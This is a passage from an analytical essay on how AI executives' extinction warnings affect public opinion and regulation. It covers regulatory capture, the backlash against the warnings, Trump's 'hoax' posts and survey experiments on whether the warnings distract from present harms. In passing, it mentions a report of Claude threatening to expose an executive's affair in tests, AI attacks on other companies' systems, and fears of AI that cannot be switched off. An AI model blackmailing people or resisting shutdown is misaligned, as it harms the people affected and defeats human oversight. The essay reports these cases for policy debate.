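The argument also depends on the premise that these effects draw attention away from harm happening now. Swoboda and colleagues found most of this unsupported. They say ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom than fear of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. The researchers also think a company that raised the alarm to avoid regulation would be taking a risk, because alarmed politicians might regulate it. They acknowledge some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data may do little to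 prevent a catastrophe.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, has a stake in the answer because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Bills on deepfakes also show only that legislators kept working on present harms, not that they did as much as they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction. Nobody can test that directly on legislators, but researchers have tested the same claim on members of the public in survey experiments.

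### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules or regulators to serve the regulated companies rather than the public. The economist George Stigler contributed most to the theory. Yandle (2021) recalls in *George J. Stigler's theory of economic regulation* that, until Stigler's 1971 article, most scholars believed officials tried above all to respond to what the public wanted. Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies with a great deal to gain will organise and lobby, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not.

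Bruce Yandle came to his own version of the theory through his work at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body he joined in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew plenty. He also found that some of the companies they regulated did not mind costly rules and were even afraid he would get rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also support them because they remove legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought that such efforts succeed best when they address a widespread public concern. The resulting laws are also hard to undo, since two very different groups will defend them.

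The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, casts advocates of AI safety as the Baptists. That leaves the large AI companies as the bootleggers, but Altman and Amodei complicate the comparison because they warn of the risks themselves and may also profit from regulation.

Large AI companies could profit from regulation if complying costs small competitors as much as it costs them. Suppose a law requires a $5 million safety audit for every new model. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.025 percent of it on an audit, but a start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend 50 percent. If the law exempted small companies, or models below some level of capability, the start-up would pay nothing. Whether a testing law shuts out newcomers therefore depends on details like these, which warnings about extinction do not include.

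AI regulation may be especially prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons: the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek advice from the people who know most, many of whom work for the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that none of this has to involve corruption. Companies can also gain influence through the safety tools they build. If a regulator accepts a company's own test as proof of safety, for example, the company decides what counts as safe. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use privacy technology, evaluation methods and alignment techniques to influence the law, as well as to solve the problems these tools are meant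 for.

Capture can also mean that companies get weak rules, or none. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* mainly feared this outcome, along with rules that stress some policy goals at the expense of others. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers take up, as a way industry gets what it wants, and 13 named advocacy. An industry warning can affect the agenda. But the experts were describing what they had seen or feared, and interviews cannot establish how often companies succeed.

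To show regulatory capture, a critic has to show that the resulting rules are weak or that they exclude competitors, and a warning alone doesn't prove either. Proof that a company profits from a law wouldn't make the law a bad one, just as the bootleggers' profits don't prove that Sunday drinking is harmless. The useful evidence is in the text of the rules, which can show who has to obey them, who designs the tests, and what happens to a company that fails. Under the capture theory, Amodei's proposal to let competitors agree on safety standards deserves particular suspicion.

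Companies' responses to actual bills fit the fear that they want weak rules better than the fear that they want rules to keep out newcomers. According to the AI Now Institute, which is itself critical of industry-led rules, large parts of the industry fought SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed, although it applied only to the largest companies and their most advanced models. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* describes lobbying against regulation by IBM and Meta. Greg Brockman, who joined Altman in November 2026 in proposing limits on superintelligence, had earlier helped found a political fund that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies", Birhane and colleagues report. If large AI companies wanted costly rules to keep out competitors, one would expect them to have supported more of the bills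 legislators wrote. However, the companies do not all want the same thing, and one that opposes a current bill may still hope to write a later one.

### What the companies stood to gain in September 2026

In an Associated Press report that ABC News published on 27 September, two weeks after Amodei's essay, Garance Burke asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings. She pointed to the midterm elections in November and to the large sums that the companies and their investors stood to make from selling shares to the public. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told her that the companies seemed to want public favour and the chance to set the terms of their own safety measures while no law did so. Burke wrote that when Coxon resigned and called for a pause, the companies saw an opportunity to present themselves as the cautious leaders of the market.

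Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that the warnings distract from risks that exist today. She said that talk of unproven threats puts Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position than talk of data centres, hacking incidents, mass surveillance or war. "Once again we're talking about existential risk", she said, and gave the example of military AI, where "these systems are already used to kill people".

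Shoker's weapons example is strong because we know that weapons kill without relying on a forecast. Her point about hacking is weaker because Amodei cited AI attacks on other companies' systems as a reason for slowing down. His warning therefore drew attention to the incidents, even if he would rather discuss them on his own terms.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, offered a different explanation in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026), a shorter version of the same report. He thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors before the share sales and to prepare for a political shift after the midterms. By presenting themselves as the safest bet, the largest companies could attract capital and computing power that smaller competitors also need. "They're creating a wall or a moat within this sector",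 he said, with safety as the reason. If he is right, the companies could gain from their warnings even if Congress never acts, although people often use the word "moat" for a barrier that regulation creates.

The companies replied briefly. A spokesperson for Anthropic said that it had been calling for regulation for several years. This counters the suspicion that Anthropic took up the subject just before its share sale, but leaves open which rules it wants. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But Bourgeois also said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", and a critic who suspects the companies of preferring to regulate themselves is unlikely to find that reassuring.

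Burke's report shows that the companies had something to gain from the warnings, and her sources were well placed to judge that, but the executives' intentions are still a matter of inference. The share sales also gave them a reason to keep quiet, because talk of danger and delay can discourage investors.

### What each argument predicts

| Argument | Public opinion after a warning | Law | What would count against it |
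|---|---|---|---|
| Criti-hype | People think AI is more powerful, whether or not they want more rules | Laws address imagined abilities and miss the harm that real products do | People become more worried without thinking AI more capable, or the abilities prove real |
| Distraction | Concern about bias, jobs, privacy and similar harms falls | Bills on present harms stall, or leave room for voluntary promises | Concern about present harms holds steady or rises, and bills on them keep passing |
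| Regulatory capture | Support for regulation in general may well rise, while few people look at the details | Rules are weak, or they burden newcomers more than the largest companies | Strict rules fall mainly on the largest companies, over their opposition |

Capture theory deals least with public opinion. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* observes that voters have almost no part in Yandle's 1983 article. In a later book, Yandle and a co-author describe bootleggers as fooling voters by exploiting their moral sympathy and their "rational ignorance", which means that it is not worth an ordinary person's time to study a law that one vote will not change. On that account, a successful industry warning would raise support for regulation, and the companies would then decide what kind of regulation it was. The view that warnings build support also predicts a rise, so finding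 one in a poll would not show which view is right. A survey experiment could show this only if it asked about particular rules that would help or hurt the companies.

Like Fight for the Future, DAIR, where Baker works, distrusts the warnings but wants regulation. It favors rules on transparency, accountability and the treatment of workers. Bristow and colleagues found that people who worry mainly about present harms and people who worry mainly about extinction support many of the same policies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, is just as suspicious of the warnings, which he blames on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". But he concludes that the calls to slow AI down are fearmongering and that the government should ignore them.

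## The view that the warnings provoke a backlash

If the warnings lead many voters to agree with Sacks, they will have caused a backlash, which here means that a message turns opinion against itself, the messenger or the proposed policy. Journalists and executives use the word more loosely, for any hostility to AI. This hides the difference between opposing AI and opposing the warnings, their source or the policy, which matters for regulation.

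Hostility to AI and its makers may well increase support for regulation, so a backlash would erode that support only if it were directed at the people who warn or at regulation itself. Suppose three voters hear Amodei say that AI could soon take over the internet. One is furious that he is building it and calls her senator to demand a law. Another decides that Amodei wants to push up his company's share price, and stops listening to anyone who talks about extinction. A third believes him but thinks an American law would give China the lead. A newspaper might count all three as part of an "AI backlash", though the first wants more regulation.

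### Hostility to AI and its makers

By April 2026 an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters had found that 26 percent viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively. That made AI less popular than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*. Several chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a "ban AI" movement before the 2028 election. Sacks blamed the executives, saying on his podcast, All-In, "They're scaring the bejeezus out of the public." A Capital Brief opinion piece, *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, called it odd that founders who had talked for years about the end of the world seemed baffled when people believed them.

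Other polls were just as bad for the industry. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* cited a Gallup survey in which 18 percent of people aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI, and YouGov polling in which negative views of AI had risen from 34 percent to just over 50 percent in three years. Executives were warning about extinction for roughly those three years, but most people also first used a chatbot in that period, so the timing is weak evidence that the warnings caused the rise.

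The remarks that drew most of the blame were about jobs, not extinction. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, pointed to Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs, and to a prediction by Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman that it would automate most office work within 18 months. People also had complaints unrelated to executives' speeches, such as higher electricity bills and the danger to children. Fortune (2026) reported that Zach Hrynowski, a researcher at Gallup, partly blamed the shrinking job market for young people's anger. Developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance, which can stem from concerns unrelated to superintelligence, such as noise.

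Warnings of extinction therefore probably explain only a small part of AI's unpopularity. Whatever its cause, that unpopularity does not seem to hurt support for regulation. In an Economist/YouGov poll, more than 70 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. Axios noted that gloomy talk from chief executives "could backfire" by encouraging voters to push for regulation. ControlAI would consider that outcome a success, although a company that wants no rules would consider it a backlash.

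### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. According to the federal complaint, he was carrying a document that described a plan to kill Altman, referred to humanity's "impending extinction" and appeared to list other AI executives.

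Within days of the attack, several people blamed those who warn about AI. In a post quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Krishnan also called the attack the logical outcome of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy, said that such ideas "do have consequences". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of the suspect's posts on the chat service Discord and concluded that "AI existential risk" rhetoric had radicalised him over a long period.

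Altman wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives" (Mother Jones, 2026). He was referring to a New Yorker investigation published that week, rather than to AI companies' warnings. Most of the people interviewed for the investigation described him as power-hungry and manipulative.

There is reasonable evidence that the suspect believed AI would cause extinction. Besides the document, a Substack account in his name had discussed the Yudkowsky and Soares book, although the FBI said in April that it still had work to do on the account. The evidence that the rhetoric caused the attack is much weaker. He pleaded not guilty, and in July his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone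 and have not attacked anybody. If hearing it did contribute, some of the blame would fall on AI executives as well as the industry's critics, since the executives had often warned of disaster too, as people replying to Krishnan pointed out.

Alternatively, Robert Wright (2026), in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*, thought that the belief that rich and powerful men are preventing a serious debate about regulation drives some worried people to extremes. His example was Greg Brockman's support for a political fund that opposes AI rules. Wright saw no reason to think that Yudkowsky's arguments influenced the suspect more than this sense of being shut out. He was speculating, as Krishnan was, and one man's motives are weak evidence for either theory.

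A pattern of similar attacks would be better evidence, but Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, had counted at least six cases within a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. The most serious incident of this kind was a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis council member who supported a data centre. He found a note reading "No data centers", which suggests a dispute over land and power bills more than extinction.

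The attack could still affect regulation if people came to associate anyone who warns of extinction with violence. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, rejected the blame but accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. He said preventing radicalisation had to be a continuing effort.

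### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks began campaigning against the people who warn of existential risk well before the attack. In November 2025 he argued on X that American distrust of AI was manufactured. He relied on research by Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. Both are associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. By her count, these donors had given more than $1 billion. Sacks called the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported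 that he blamed "propaganda money" for the American figure.

Donors did spend the money, but the two percentages cannot show what effect it had, because China and the United States also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth. A Stanford report cited by Axios found that people in developing countries generally trust AI more than Americans do, which suggests a cause broader than American philanthropy. For a decade, donors also mainly tried to persuade elite institutions rather than the public, and safety groups only recently began trying to reach a mass audience by sponsoring YouTube videos and training influencers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

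Another problem for Sacks's view is that Americans' main fears about AI differ from the donors'. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who promote AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. This finding is awkward for the group, which makes it more believable. A campaign about extinction is unlikely to be the main cause of worries about cheating and jobs, though it might have made people uneasy about AI in general.

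*How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who honestly fear extinction, though it disagrees with them deeply. It objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. A reader persuaded by the letter might still trust a worried scientist but discount a campaign that had tested its slogans.

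People who issue warnings can also lose standing among their colleagues. "Doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, according to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, and status influences how many talented people choose to work on safety instead of making AI more powerful. If so, ridicule could reduce the number of credible insiders even if the public never joined in.

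### President Trump's "HOAX" posts

After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (a psychological operation) tied to the election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI. Trump was milder at first. When asked about extinction on Thursday 10 September, he said that he had no concerns about it and worried instead about losing to China, over which he claimed a lead of about a year. By Monday, two days after Amodei's essay, he was calling the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a "HOAX" on social media. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he said a "SICK conspiracy" was under way against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

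Trump put the fear of AI in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) described this as recasting a long and complex debate in "partisan grammar". Supporters with firm opinions about the impeachments now knew which side to take on AI safety, even if they had never thought about it before.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He disbelieved the warnings because the companies appeared to be acting against their own interests, which is the same reason some people find such warnings persuasive. Bruce Yandle found companies that defended costly rules, which partly answers Trump's question, but a voter can't judge from the question or from Yandle's examples whether AI is dangerous.

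Campaigners may find his appeal to the race with China harder to answer than the word "hoax", because it works even on people who believe the warnings. Someone can think that AI might escape human control and still prefer that Americans build it first. Amodei's plan to coordinate with authoritarian governments is partly an attempt to meet that objection.

The warnings seem to have changed how loudly and personally Trump campaigned on regulation, but they did not turn him against it. He revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, and issued a fuller one of his own only in June 2026. He is also not consistently opposed to restraint, since he boasted in the same burst of posts that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reported that Vice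 President JD Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, backed him, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

### The technopanic argument

A more scholarly case against the warnings appeared in May 2024. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, use "technopanic" for an intense reaction by the public, politicians and academics to a new technology. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics argue calmly. Their target is rhetoric meant to frighten people into extreme measures. They list its signs:

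- religious language about godlike machines and the end of the world
- repeated allusions to films such as *The Terminator*
- calls for sweeping controls, sometimes worldwide or military
- silence about what those controls would cost

One of their main examples is a 2023 essay in Time in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They also describe how, after a few outlets ran stories about extinction, others competed to run more alarming headlines, until Time put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover in June 2023.

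Weiss-Blatt and colleagues portray the executives as salesmen. Weiss-Blatt distinguishes "Panic-as-a-Business", in which groups raise money to prevent a catastrophe, from "AI Panic Marketing", in which companies advertise a godlike AI and their own ability to control it. For instance, The New York Times published a profile of Anthropic's worried staff on the day the company launched its chatbot Claude 2. This criticism is close to Lee Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype. But critics such as DAIR want more regulation, while Weiss-Blatt and colleagues fear that hype will produce too much. They argue that frightened policymakers may adopt strict rules that stifle useful inventions.

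So the technopanic argument implies that warnings build support for regulation, at least for a while. Its supporters agree with ControlAI about that effect but don't welcome it, because they dislike regulation. The paper's quotations are good evidence that some writers used extreme language in 2023. But they were chosen because they were extreme, so they can't show how typical such language was or how many readers it frightened.

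ITIF's *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"* (2023), an earlier paper from a technology think tank in Washington, based its advice on the same idea. It urged policymakers to work out where generative AI stood in a recurring cycle of panic, and to pause any new legislation aimed at it until the last stage. A legislator who accepts this will treat louder warnings as a stronger reason to hold off legislating. The advice is sensible if the fear is unfounded, but it gives the legislator no way to tell a panic from a justified alarm, which would also grow louder as the danger approached.

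Techdirt's year-end review, *2024*, claimed that the panic had peaked and then backfired, and offered the EU's AI Act and California's SB 1047 as cautionary tales. This claim is compatible with the fear of overregulation if alarm first produces an ambitious bill and the bill then provokes resistance. But the EU adopted its act in 2024, while Newsom vetoed SB 1047. His veto is weak evidence that the public had tired of warnings, because it followed heavy lobbying.

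### How party cues could split a popular issue

Few voters read AI bills, and many judge a bill by who supports it. A signal of where a party or its leaders stand is called a party cue. People move towards the positions of leaders they trust and away from those of leaders they dislike. While leaders agree or say nothing, Republican and Democratic voters have little reason to differ. When leaders argue in public, the voters who follow politics most closely learn the party positions first, and opinion can divide along party lines even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

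In the summer of 2026 there was broad agreement to lose. The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults between 18 and 29 June, and Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reported these levels of support:

| Proposed rule | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety test results for their most powerful AI systems | 90% | 88% |
| Independent third parties must review the most powerful models | 91% | 87% |
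| The government may block the release of a system found to pose a risk | 83% | 80% |

Such high figures are partly due to people readily agreeing with a reasonable-sounding rule when nobody mentions its drawbacks. The similarity between the parties is more telling, because the Trump administration and Anthropic were already in open dispute over the safety of a new model. Asked who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 53 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans chose the government. The parties differed somewhat more on the pace of AI, which 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans in the Economist/YouGov poll thought was too fast. These questions were each asked once, before Trump's "hoax" posts, so the results give a starting point but not a trend. Pollsters would need to ask both parties the same questions again after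 September to show whether Republicans had changed their views.

If a quarter of the Republicans who favour independent review abandoned it because Trump opposed it, Republican support would fall from 87 to about 65 percent, and the gap between the parties would grow from 4 points to about 26. Most Republicans would still want the rule, but a Republican senator could no longer vote for it without siding against the president.

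Verasight included a small experiment on this kind of effect in its survey. It asked respondents about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. It told a random half of them that the idea came from Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and showed the others no name.

| Support for the stock transfer | Sanders not named | Sanders named |
|---|---|---|
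| All respondents | 69% | 64% |
| Republicans | 59% | 48% |

Naming Sanders reduced Republican support by 11 points, from a majority to a minority. That drop is less certain than it looks, because the experiment split the Republicans, already a smaller group than the full sample, in two. If about a third of the respondents were Republicans, and allowing for the weighting implied by Verasight's published margin, the margin of error on the drop is roughly 10 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from 1 to 21 points. Chance alone could have produced the 5-point drop among all respondents.

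The experiment also differs from the situation in September. Public ownership of companies is a traditional cause of the left, so Republicans may have inferred something about the proposal's purpose, as well as its party, from Sanders' name. They also already oppose him, and rejecting an opponent's idea is different from giving up one's own opinion because a trusted leader disagrees. Most importantly, the experiment asked about a stock transfer rather than a safety rule, and nobody in it read a warning about extinction. It is some evidence that a partisan name can reduce support for an AI measure, but it doesn't show whether Amodei's name would do so, or whether Trump's opposition would do more.

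Republican voters are also hearing conflicting messages from conservatives. Trump, Vance and Johnson dismiss the warnings, but some Republicans in Congress, such as Anna Paulina Luna, want action. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck have endorsed a declaration calling for human control of AI and accountability for the companies, as have Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Republicans who worry about AI can therefore find prominent conservatives who share their view. But Merve Hickok, who leads the non-profit Center for AI & Digital Policy, thinks money has already polarised the field. She told the Inquirer that policymakers now see AI safety "as either something to lean into" or something to push back against, when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention.

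## Does talk of extinction crowd out concern about present harms?

Hickok's complaint about where policymakers focus is close to the distraction hypothesis, which van Erven and Kayser-Bril defend. In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Distraction could mean that someone who reads about extinction becomes less worried about biased hiring software. It could also mean that editors and legislators give such software less attention, whatever their readers and voters think of it. Researchers have tested the effect on individuals with experiments, but the evidence for newspapers and legislatures is indirect.

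### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this most directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three survey experiments in 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

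Each experiment had four groups. One read the headlines and opening lines of five stories about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read five about harm AI is doing now, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in answers would come from the subject and not the writing style.

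Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it. They later suspected that this question, which they call capability, mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. So in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group.

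| What people rated | Survey | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
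| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, 69 tests would produce three or four false positives on average even if no headline changed anyone's mind, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

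The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. Six of the seven estimated effects on those ratings are positive, though only the February one is clearly above zero.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly misses the threshold after adjustment. It is the critics' best evidence in these experiments and fits their account, since a biased hiring decision may well look minor to someone who has just read about human extinction. But the fall did not recur in June. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. The surveys differed, however, in who took part and how many statements they rated. Half of the May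 participants were British, and each May participant rated one statement of each kind, while the Americans in June rated all of them.

Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is fair, but their title is a little stronger than the May result allows. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

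In June, people in the control group, whom no one had tried to influence, rated immediate risks well above existential ones for both AI's capability to cause them and their likelihood. People who had just read about extinction did the same. Hoes and Gilardi describe this as much greater concern about immediate harms, but their three questions, on capability, likelihood and impact, did not measure worry. Someone can think extinction improbable and still worry about it more than about misinformation. People also rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is strange if they were thinking about the number of lives at stake.

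Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not test repeated exposure. Participants read five headlines once, whereas someone who followed the news in September 2026 saw the same warning for weeks. Participants could also rate every risk highly, so they did not have to give up attention to one harm to attend to another. The experiments also did not vary the messenger, so they cannot show whether the same warning would distract people more or less if it came from the head of an AI company.

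### Can one worry raise another?

Most of the estimates for immediate risks are in the opposite direction to a distraction effect. Some people would expect this because they argue that worries about AI are what economists call complements, so more of one leads to more of another, as buying printers leads people to buy ink. Katja Grace made a version of this argument when she replied to van Erven that different concerns add together as a reason to be careful.

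There are two main reasons to expect concern about extinction and concern about present harms to rise together. First, the same fact can be evidence for several dangers. Someone who learns that companies cannot fully control their models has reason to expect both bad medical advice from a chatbot now and a more serious loss of control later. Second, fear may spread without new evidence, because a person who has come to dislike AI in general will tend to think worse of each thing it does.

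A rise in both worries would not be enough to prove the argument. Extinction headlines also describe AI as extremely powerful, and readers who believe them may expect it to do more of everything, both harm and good, such as curing diseases. That would be what Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype", criticism that spreads the makers' claims. Ratings of AI's benefits could help tell the two explanations apart.

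| Explanation | Existential risks | Present harms | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Rise | Fall | No clear prediction |
| Separate worries | Rise | No change | No change |
| Complements | Rise | Rise | No change or fall |
| AI seems more powerful | Rise | Rise | Rise |

In February, the rise for immediate risks was about two-thirds as large as the rise for existential risks, which is consistent with one concern reinforcing the other. In June it was about half as large on the same five-point scale, and could have been due to chance. The likelihood ratings barely changed in June. They are a cleaner measure than the capability ratings, because the capability question asks partly about what AI can do, so a higher rating could mean that people were more impressed rather than more worried. This evidence suggests that the worries are mostly separate, with perhaps a weak tendency to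 rise together.

If concern about extinction and concern about present harms reinforce each other, headlines about biased software should make people more worried about extinction too. The effect should also hold when people have to choose between the two, such as when dividing a fixed research budget. Someone who has become more worried about both might still move all the money to extinction.

### Longer exposure to alarming material

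Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people seven or eight pages to read rather than five headlines. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as writing that a model "thinks", changes what readers believe, and found that it made little difference. To check that any text could change opinions in one sitting, they also gave 100 Americans a packet of alarming articles, which they called the Doomsday condition. The packet contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on tests in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Ninety-seven of the 100 passed a reading test and stayed in the analysis.

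The packet did change opinions. On five-point scales, the average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a real change than no change. The factor was about 37 for safety testing and more than 147,000 for AI's effect on society.

The survey's questions about AI replacing human workers came closest to a present harm. Their combined score was 0.20 both before and after people read the packet about catastrophe, but this score can hide opposite changes because it counts people who would rather have an AI doctor together with people who expect AI to put human experts out of work. After reading the packet, the share who wanted an AI doctor fell by 6 percentage points and the share who expected experts to lose their jobs rose by 9.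 With so few people, neither change is conclusive.

Among people who read the Doomsday packet, average agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell slightly, from 3.21 to 3.07, probably because Hou and colleagues used different, more extreme statements afterward. One suggested that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell much more among people who read neutral articles, by between 0.29 and 0.75 points depending on the packet. People were assigned packets at random, so comparing the groups is fairer than comparing answers before and after, and it suggests that the Doomsday packet made people more worried about control. However, Hou and colleagues did not test that difference. The packet also covered other fears, including Hinton's concern in the Times article about a flood of false information online, so the result cannot show the effect of talk of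 extinction by itself.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at an evening event at Harvard in March 2026, asking the same questions at the start and end. In between, the audience spent about an hour on the argument that AI poses an existential risk. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times.

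The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. Sixty-one percent of people gave the same answer both times. The largest shift was among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimate and none of whom lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

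These 89 people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and 93 percent of them already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a poll that year. The survey had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him. It also had no question about present harms, so it isn't direct evidence about distraction. It does reveal a gap in the other research, because someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not has a much stronger reason to treat biased software as secondary than someone whose rating rose by a quarter of a point. If concern about extinction distracts individuals from present harms, audiences like this one are a good place to look for the effect.

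### Limited space in newspapers and legislatures

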